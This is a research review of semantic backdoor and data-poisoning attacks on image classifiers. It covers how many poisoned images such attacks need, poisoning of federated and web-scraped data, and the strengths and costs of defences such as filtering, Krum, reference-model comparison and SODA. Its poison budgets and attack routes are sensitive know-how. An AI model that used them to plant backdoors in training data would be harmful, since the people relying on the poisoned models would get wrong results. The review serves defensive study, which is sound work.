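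Because this last step alters the test image, the reported success rate doesn't measure a semantic-attribute backdoor. Some unaltered photographs should also trigger the rule, since the feature comes from real images. Xu and colleagues use this to explain why earlier attacks of this kind reduced clean accuracy. If an attacker relabels 10% of the training images because of some feature, roughly 10% of ordinary test images will have that feature too. Averaged over six datasets, the earlier attacks needed 10% poison for a 50.9% success rate and lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. The new attack reached 92.1% with 0.5% poison and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

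On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.5% per source class is 25 images in each class, or 225 to 250 in total, depending on whether the target class is included. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of 97.9%, but a later comparison gives 100.0% at 0.5% and 98.5% at 0.1%, which is about 50 images. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images, split into 100 classes, but the success rate there was only 45.9% at 0.1%. The number and share of poisoned images were the same on both datasets, so neither can explain the difference.

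The attack still succeeded 90.3% of the time when the attacker had access to only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, so a single annotator on a large project could carry it out.

One result in the same comparison is more informative about attributes like green paint. Xu and colleagues removed the L_info term, chose darkness as the trigger by hand, and relabelled the darkest images in the dataset. They then used a generator to darken the test images.

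| Share of CIFAR-10 relabelled | Images | Success, darkest images | Success, optimized feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.87% | 98.5% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 11.4% | 100.0% |
| 1% | 500 | 42.9% | 100.0% |

Doubling the relabelled images from 250 to 500 nearly quadrupled the success rate. People can see and name darkness, so these results are the closest thing to a curve of success rate against poison count for a natural attribute in centralized training.

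One attribute is weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that manually designed triggers are ineffective. Darkness is also an awkward choice because it has no natural boundary. Images just short of the cut-off kept their correct labels but looked almost the same as the poisoned ones, whereas green cars differ much more sharply from red ones. The low success rate may also be partly due to the generator, if the darkened test images did not look much like naturally dark ones.

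### Why the green-car figures don't convert

The federated green-car experiment used 27 poisoned photographs per attacker, with attackers making up 1% or 20% of the participants. These figures don't give a poison budget for a pooled dataset, because the poisoned share depends on which total is used as the denominator.

| What the share describes | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct green cars among all CIFAR-10 training images | 27 / 50,000 | 0.05% |
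| Distinct green cars among the attacker's own images | 27 / 667 | 4% |
| Green cars in each of the attacker's batches | 20 / 64 | 31% |
| Weight of green cars in the average update, with 20% attackers | 31% × 20% | 6% |

None of them is a centralized budget. The first leaves out how often the attacker repeated each photograph, and the second and third describe only the attacker's device. The fourth comes closest, but it would be a centralized budget only if averaging several separately trained models had the same effect as training one model on all their data. The effects differ because each participant's copy can change a lot to fit its own data before the server averages it with the others.

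The 1% of participants and the 0.5–1% in Wang and colleagues' experiments both measure access to the training process, so neither figure has an equivalent in a pooled dataset.

One part of the green-car experiment resembles centralized training, because the attacker first trains a nearly finished model on a single small dataset. Its success suggests that 27 photographs can be enough to plant a backdoor when they fill almost a third of every batch and the dataset contains no correctly labelled green cars, but someone who contributes photographs to a pooled dataset has neither advantage.

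Nobody seems to have published a curve of attack success against the number of poisoned green cars in centralized training. Sun and colleagues use green cars labelled as frogs to test SODA, their backdoor detector, but that test doesn't require finding the minimum number of poisoned images needed for a working backdoor. For now, that minimum has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

That evidence suggests that an attacker would need more than 60 poisoned images, a ratio of 2 in CIFAR-10. At this ratio, even the five easiest clusters suffered average damage of only 48% to 63%, and named groups have generally been harder to attack than clusters. A few hundred images seems a more plausible guess for a reliable backdoor. Testing this guess would take little compute. The experiment would train the same network with 30, 60, 120, 240 and 480 poisoned green cars, several times each, and test every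 version on new photographs of green cars.

### The budgets side by side

The table lists results from centralized training for natural groups, objects and features. "Damage" means target damage and "success" means attack success rate, so the two are not directly comparable.

| Study | Attribute and dataset | Poisoned images | Poison share | Ratio | Result | Unseen members tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
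| Jagielski and colleagues | Worst cluster, CIFAR-10, large network | 126 or 144 | 0.50% or 0.57% | 1 | 73.8% damage | Yes |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Worst cluster, UTKFace, large network | 29 | 0.41% | 1 | 50.0% damage | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Named groups with about 3% of CelebA | About 3,300, relabelled | 2% | 2 | Up to about 25% damage | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Smallest named groups, CelebA | From 151, relabelled | From 0.09% | 2 | About 9% damage on average | Yes |
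| Chen and colleagues | Black sunglasses, YouTube faces | 40 | 0.007% | Unknown | 100% success for two of five wearers | Yes, new wearers |
| Berta and colleagues | Unrelated category added to a CIFAR-10 class | 2,500 | Nearly 5% | No correct examples | 90% success | Yes |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | One particular car, CIFAR-10 | 500, labels still correct | 1% | Not applicable | 83% success | Yes, new views |
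| Xu and colleagues | Optimized natural feature, CIFAR-10 | 225–250, relabelled | 0.5% per source class | No clear group | 97.9% or 100.0% success | New images, altered by a generator |
| Xu and colleagues | Darkness, CIFAR-10 | 250, relabelled | 0.5% | No clear group | 11.4% success | New images, altered by a generator |

Poison share barely predicts the results. The sunglasses attack used the smallest share and had one of the best results, while attacks on the larger CelebA groups used 2% and did modest damage. The ratio is a better predictor within one experiment but fails across experiments, since a ratio of 2 did less damage to CelebA's named groups than a ratio of 1 did to the worst clusters. How easily the network can tell the attacked images from the rest seems to be a better predictor. Sunglasses and optimized features are easy to distinguish, whereas hair colour combined with age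 and build presumably isn't.

### Attacks that need no poisoned data

All these budgets assume an attacker who corrupts the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker instead tampers with the code that computes the loss and leaves the dataset alone. As each batch arrives, the code makes backdoored copies of its images, gives them the attacker's label, and has training minimize

loss = a₀ × L_main + a₁ × L_backdoor.

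L_main is the ordinary loss and L_backdoor is the loss on the copies. The code keeps adjusting the weights a₀ and a₁ so that the model does well at both tasks. The attacker never needs to see the training data or the finished model.

If the training code makes one poisoned copy of every image, half of the images the network learns from are poisoned. The poisoned count is still zero by the usual measures, and inspecting every stored image and label would reveal nothing wrong. The attacker can also keep the proportion of poisoned images fixed as the dataset grows, which someone who only contributes photographs cannot do.

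Code that adds a patch to an image is easy to write, but code that turns a photograph of a frog into one of a green car is much harder. To use a natural attribute as the trigger, the code could instead find images that already have it and change their labels during training. The malicious software in *(A)iSpy* does this, and in CIFAR-10 it would have to overwrite only 30 labels to leave no correctly labelled green cars.

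### What the counts mean for data from the web

An attacker can poison web data without breaking into any system. Jagielski and colleagues assume that the attacker publishes poisoned examples and the developer later collects them with other data. As an example, they cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with. Someone with a few Reddit accounts could have added pages to that training set.

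Who can attack an image classifier also depends on where its labels come from. If the developer takes labels from captions or search terms, anyone who posts a green car captioned "bird" might supply a false one. If paid annotators label the images, the false caption has no effect, and the more likely attacker is an annotator like the one Xu and colleagues describe.

Even if a developer used captions as labels, most of the images an attacker posted would probably never reach the training set. If the developer collected one in 50 of them and filtering removed half of those, the attacker would have to post 6,000 images to get 60 poisoned green cars into a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. These rates are invented, but any realistic attack has to allow for some loss of this kind.

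The size of the collection matters more. If 10 million images included green cars as often as CIFAR-10 does, 6,000 would be correctly labeled green cars. Two poisoned images for each of those would mean 12,000 poisoned images, or 1.2 million posts at the same rates. In a very large dataset, the number of correctly labeled examples therefore protects a common attribute fairly well.

A rare attribute has little of this protection. If a marking appears on only five cars in the whole collection, an attacker needs ten poisoned images, or 1,000 posts, to reach a ratio of 2. Gupta and colleagues' results for small groups suggest that ten images may be too few for a network to learn the marking at all, but the attacker can post more. With 50,000 posts, the dataset would contain 500 poisoned images of the marking and five correct ones. The poisoned images would still be only 0.005% of the dataset.

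## What defenders can do, and what it costs honest rare data

A defender who suspects a dataset is poisoned can look for training examples that don't fit the rest and remove them. But a green car labelled "bird" stands out for much the same reasons as a correctly labelled photograph of an ostrich. Both look unlike most pictures of birds, and a partly trained network will probably predict something other than "bird" for both. A filter that removes the car may well remove the ostrich too, leaving the classifier fewer ostriches to learn from.

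Correctly labelled green cars are also at risk. If poisoned images outnumber them, the network may learn to classify green cars as birds, which makes the correct labels look like mistakes.

### Filtering the training data

Jagielski and colleagues tested several filters in centralized training, on the small UTKFace gender classifier. TRIM trains a model, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, and retrains on them, repeating until the selection stops changing. SEVER also works in rounds, but scores examples by their gradients and removes those that seem to bias the direction of training. The experimenters allowed up to five rounds and gave both filters the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real defender wouldn't know.

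The table gives the target damage for four of the worst-hit clusters at a poison-to-group ratio of 2. A negative number means the filtered model did better on the cluster than the clean model.

| Cluster | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 48% | −2% | 17% |
| Second | 31% | 6% | 17% |
| Third | 29% | 19% | 18% |
| Fourth | 24% | 26% | 18% |

On average, TRIM lowered the damage from 33% to 12% and SEVER lowered it to about 18%. At a ratio of 1, SEVER lowered it from 19% to 9% and TRIM lowered it to 14%. These averages are better than the paper's emphasis on the filters' limitations suggests, but a defender can't tell in advance which clusters a filter will protect. The averages probably also overstate the filters' benefit, because these clusters had the highest damage in the unfiltered runs. With so few test images per cluster, retraining without a filter might have produced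 lower figures too.

The TRIM filter removes exactly as many images as the attacker added, so for each poisoned image it misses, it removes an honest one. Jagielski and colleagues don't report which honest images it removed.

TRIM can make an attack worse. In one example using logistic regression, an attacker added 30 poisoned points to one of three groups of 20 artificial points. The model tended to predict the false label in that group, so the correct points had the higher loss and TRIM treated them as the attack.

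Surprisingly, TRIM worked best on the first two face clusters, where poisoned images also outnumbered correct ones, possibly because only the network's last layer was trainable. Correctly labelled faces outside the cluster may have kept that layer from fitting the poisoned images, so their loss stayed high enough for TRIM to find them. A network flexible enough to treat the cluster separately might fit the poisoned images, and TRIM could then miss them.

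The other two filters look for backdoors in the network's internal representations. Activation clustering splits each label's images into two clusters by their representations. The method relies on the poisoned images forming their own cluster, which the defender can discard. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which a label's representations vary most, then discards the images that lie furthest out in that direction. Jagielski and colleagues tested both on the worst-hit UTKFace cluster at a ratio of 1.

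| Filter | Poison found | Training set removed | Target damage before | Target damage after | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 3.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 45% | 15% | 22.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

Activation clustering found all the poisoned images but barely reduced the damage. The cluster had about 40 poisoned images, and the filter removed roughly 1,800 images in total, or about 44 honest ones for each poisoned one. Jagielski and colleagues think losing so much data hurt the model enough to cancel out the benefit. The removed images may have included correctly labelled members of the cluster, but the paper doesn't give that number.

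Spectral signatures removed 15% of the images and found three times as much poison as random removal would have. On film reviews, the method again removed 15% of the data but found 13.3% of the poison, slightly worse than chance. Damage on the faces appeared to increase from 22.2% to 29.0%, but this may be noise. The cluster probably had only about 35 test images, so the difference amounts to two or three faces.

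### Servers that reject unusual updates

In federated learning, the server has to judge participants by their updates. Under a rule called Krum, it uses only the update closest to the others in each round. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several such updates.

Wang and colleagues tested how these rules affect honest participants with unusual data. They divided the Southwest Airlines photographs among the attacker and ten honest participants, and the honest participants labelled theirs correctly. They then recorded whose updates the server accepted during training on CIFAR-10. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. These ten honest participants were 5% of the total, so they would have supplied about one in twenty accepted updates if Krum had selected updates at random.

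Multi-Krum occasionally accepted updates from these honest participants, but only when several of them took part in the same round. Their updates presumably resembled one another, which made each look less unusual. Several attackers working together could probably exploit this effect.

In a related test, Wang and colleagues spread CIFAR-10 evenly over 90 participants, all of whom took part in every round. One honest participant also had 588 photographs of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labelled "airplane". An attacker with mislabelled Southwest planes took part for 50 rounds. The Krum defence excluded the attacker but also rejected the honest participant, and the joint model classified WOW planes poorly. With no defence, the model classified those planes better but also learned the backdoor.

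Fairness was measured as the model's accuracy on the worst-served participant's data divided by its accuracy on the best-served participant's, and this ratio was lower with Krum. The honest participant was an extreme case, though. An even share of CIFAR-10 is about 556 images, so WOW planes made up more than half of their data. The test doesn't show how Krum would treat someone with ten unusual photographs among several hundred ordinary ones.

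Another defence, adding random noise to the joint model, had a similar drawback. It weakened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and lowered it more on correctly labelled Southwest planes.

Krum stops an attacker who only poisons data, but it can help one who also controls how their own copy of the model trains. Wang and colleagues' stronger attacker repeatedly pulls that copy's parameters back to within a fixed distance of the joint model, so that the update looks ordinary. If Krum selects this update, it discards all the honest ones from that round, and the attacker's model becomes the joint model without any scaling.

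A server can check the model's mistakes instead of the size of an update. In *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, Möllering (2019) looked for abnormal changes between rounds in how errors were distributed over the CIFAR-10 classes. In one example this stopped a backdoor triggered by stripes, and in another it failed against one triggered by green cars. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but a failure on green cars would not be surprising, because a few extra cars classified as birds may be hard to see among the ordinary mistakes for those classes.

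### Checks that require knowing the group

Jagielski and colleagues point out that their theorem about learners that decide group by group covers only automatic defences. A person who knows something about the data can do better, for example by checking labels one group at a time.

Suppose an attacker has added 60 green cars labelled "bird" to CIFAR-10, which already contains 30 correctly labelled ones. If the defender checks 500 training images at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned image is about 45%, and a single wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake. If the defender collects all 90 green cars and checks five of them, the chance of seeing at least one false label is over 99%. Most of the five will probably be labelled "bird", which is much harder to dismiss as an accident.

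To check the labels, the defender has to suspect green cars in particular and be able to find them whatever their label. Searching only images labelled "car" would miss all the poison. A label check is also useless against clean-label attacks.

Jagielski and colleagues suggest a second remedy, a diverse and carefully annotated validation set, which would let the defender measure accuracy on each group. This can also reveal a clean-label attack, because it tests the model's behavior. But the validation images have to come from a source that the attacker can't corrupt, and somebody has to decide which attributes to annotate.

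Such a set is hard to build for rare groups. If green cars are as common as in CIFAR-10, a random sample of 10,000 photographs contains about six. The defender can photograph more green cars, but only if they think to test for them. Covering every combination of ten classes, ten colours and ten backgrounds would mean 1,000 groups, or 30,000 annotated photographs at 30 per group. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would also flag about 50 of those groups by chance, even in a clean model.

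The third remedy is to add correctly labelled members of the group. In the green-car example, 90 more correctly labelled photographs would lower the poison-to-group ratio from 2 to 0.5. In Jagielski and colleagues' tests on the worst CIFAR-10 clusters, the average damage was a half to two-thirds lower at a ratio of 0.5 than at 2. Correctly labelled examples also weakened the backdoor in Wang and colleagues' federated experiments.

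To protect a rare group by adding correct images of it, the defender needs to know which group to protect, but not whether anyone has attacked it or which images are false. Unlike filtering, adding correct images also improves the data for honest members of the group. It works less well when the attacker can keep adding images too. If the training data contains 500 poisoned photographs of a rare car marking, the defender would need 1,000 correct ones to bring the ratio of poisoned to correct images to 0.5, and that many may not exist.

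A developer can't do all this for every possible attribute. It seems more realistic for groups where errors would be especially harmful, such as stop signs in snow, which the developer would want to test anyway.

### Comparing a model with reference models

A customer may have to judge a model that somebody else trained. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* describes a test in which a consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer. The authority gives a training firm a clean dataset and full training instructions, then checks whether the firm added a backdoor to the model.

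The authority trains its own reference models, 14 clean and 14 poisoned. It trains the clean ones according to the instructions, varying only their random starting points and the order of the data. For each poisoned one, it adds a category of unrelated images to a single class in the training data. The authority then measures how far the firm's model is from each clean reference model and takes the median. If the median exceeds a threshold that separates the clean from the poisoned reference models, the firm fails the test.

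To compare two models, the authority gives both the same images and looks at their raw class scores, before the model converts them into probabilities. For one image, with lists of scores z₁ and z₂, the distance is

1 − cos(z₁, z₂).

The distance between the models is the standard deviation of this quantity over all the images. Berta and colleagues tried several other formulas, and this combination was the most reliable overall.

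The choice of images matters because a backdoored model behaves normally on most of them. The authority doesn't know the trigger, so it uses inversion, which means searching for images that make a model give a certain answer. It starts with a training image of some class y, whose internal representation is h, and looks for another representation h* that minimizes

0.1 × cos(h, h*) − (the probability of y, given h*).

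The first term favours a representation unlike that of the real example, while the second keeps the model's confidence in label y high. A generator network then produces an image with roughly this representation. In a model whose "horse" class also contained fruit and vegetables, the search produced fruit-like pictures that the model classified as horses. Clean models score such pictures very differently, which exposes the backdoor.

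The authority also asks the firm to use adversarial training, in which an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the training images to cause errors, and the model learns to classify the altered images correctly. Clean and poisoned models were generally easier to tell apart after this training.

Berta and colleagues report the results as the share of poisoned models caught plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect detector scores 1. All the models come from centralized training. The last column shows results for SODA, the detector from Sun and colleagues.

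| Models under test | Distance on ordinary test images | Distance on inverted images | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class poisoned, normal training | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, one class poisoned, adversarial training | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes poisoned, normal training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes poisoned, adversarial training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
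| Imagenette, including firms that hide the backdoor | 0.39 | 0.68 | Not reported |

Inverted images were better than ordinary ones at detecting backdoors only when the firm tried to hide the backdoor. In that test, some firms trained the poisoned model to imitate a clean model's scores on clean images, which makes the two hard to distinguish with ordinary photographs. A detection score of 0.68 corresponds to 84% correct verdicts when half the models are poisoned. That accuracy is useful, but the test would wrongly accuse a fair number of honest firms if most firms were honest.

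The samples were small, so a perfect score on 28 models is compatible with a true score of 0.80. The method also did badly on faces. When Berta and colleagues added photographs of an extra person to one class of a 100-person recogniser, inverted images scored 0.07, compared with 0.71 for ordinary training images. These face models were trained normally, which might explain part of the failure.

This defense takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse its reference models as long as the task stays secret. A more basic limitation is that the authority must already have a clean dataset. If poisoned images from the web had entered that dataset unnoticed, the supposedly clean reference models would have the backdoor too, and a poisoned model would look normal compared with them.

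Berta and colleagues also did not test attributes within the task. A few dozen green cars labelled "bird" might leave the model too similar to clean models to detect, but inversion could still find the backdoor if the search for unusual "birds" produced something like a car.

### SODA and the search for responsible neurons

Sun and colleagues describe SODA as a lightweight causality analysis of how a network's hidden neurons (its internal units) contribute to its predictions. It needs no pool of reference models. Causal analysis generally means changing one part of a system and observing what happens to the output. For example, a neuron that responds to green cars would normally raise the score for "car". If increasing its activity strongly raises the score for "bird", something may be wrong. SODA then repairs the network by adjusting the contribution of the responsible neurons until the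 predictions are correct.

They evaluated it on 21 networks and report that it detected and removed the backdoors while preserving accuracy.

Berta and colleagues object that SODA finds the target class by scoring every class and looking for an outlier. An attacker could hide a backdoor by planting one in every class, so that no class stands out. With adversarial training, this lowered SODA's result from 0.64 to 0.21, which is consistent with the objection. With normal training, SODA was already close to guessing when only one class was poisoned, so the lack of an outlier can't be the main reason it did poorly there.

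The low scores may not show how well SODA handles green cars, because Berta and colleagues tested it on categories from outside the task, whereas Sun and colleagues' own tests included green cars. Poisoning every class is also easy for a dishonest training firm but much harder for someone who can only contribute photographs, because they would need a separate set of poisoned images for each class.

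### How hard is detection in principle?

Wang and colleagues prove two results that seem to make detection hopeless. In the first, a defender has a network f and a function g that gives the correct output for every input. Deciding whether f and g agree on every input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every network.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has m conditions on a set of true-or-false variables, and the question is whether any assignment satisfies all of them. For each condition i, the network computes a number cᵢ between 0 and 1, which equals 1 when the assignment satisfies the condition. Its output is

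f(x) = max(0, c₁ + … + cₘ − m + 1).

If one condition fails completely, the sum is at most m − 1 and the output is 0, so the network can give a positive output only if the puzzle has a solution. If g is always 0, finding an input where the network and g differ means solving the puzzle.

This shows that some networks are hard to check, but not that ordinary image classifiers are among them. It also requires the two functions to agree on every possible arrangement of pixels, nearly all of which look like static, whereas a defender worried about green cars only needs to test the network on photographs of green cars. And a defender who had g could use it in place of the classifier.

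The second result concerns searches that follow gradients. Wang and colleagues assume that every pixel value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, so that the data fill an n-dimensional cube evenly. They construct two networks that differ only in one region,

f(x) = max(0, average of x − 1) and g(x) = max(0, average of x − ½).

The first function is 0 everywhere, and the second is positive only when the average pixel value is above ½. Outside that region both functions are flat, so a search that starts there has no slope to follow. The region fills half of the cube, because random values between 0 and 1 are as likely to average above ½ as below it. This contradicts the preprint's proof that the region is exponentially small. The proof uses an inequality that limits how often an average falls far from its expected value, but here the threshold is the expected value, so the inequality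 doesn't show that the region is small.

Raising the threshold to ¾ fixes the argument. The region then takes up at most e^(−n/8) of the cube. For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072, so this is less than one part in 10^166, and a search from a random starting point would essentially never find the region.

Photographs, however, are very different from random points in this cube. Nearly all random points are coloured static with an average pixel value between 0.48 and 0.52, whereas a bright photograph, such as one of a snowy field or of a plane against a pale sky, can easily average above ¾. It would be practically impossible for a defender to find a backdoor in this region by starting from static, but testing a few hundred ordinary photographs would probably reveal it.
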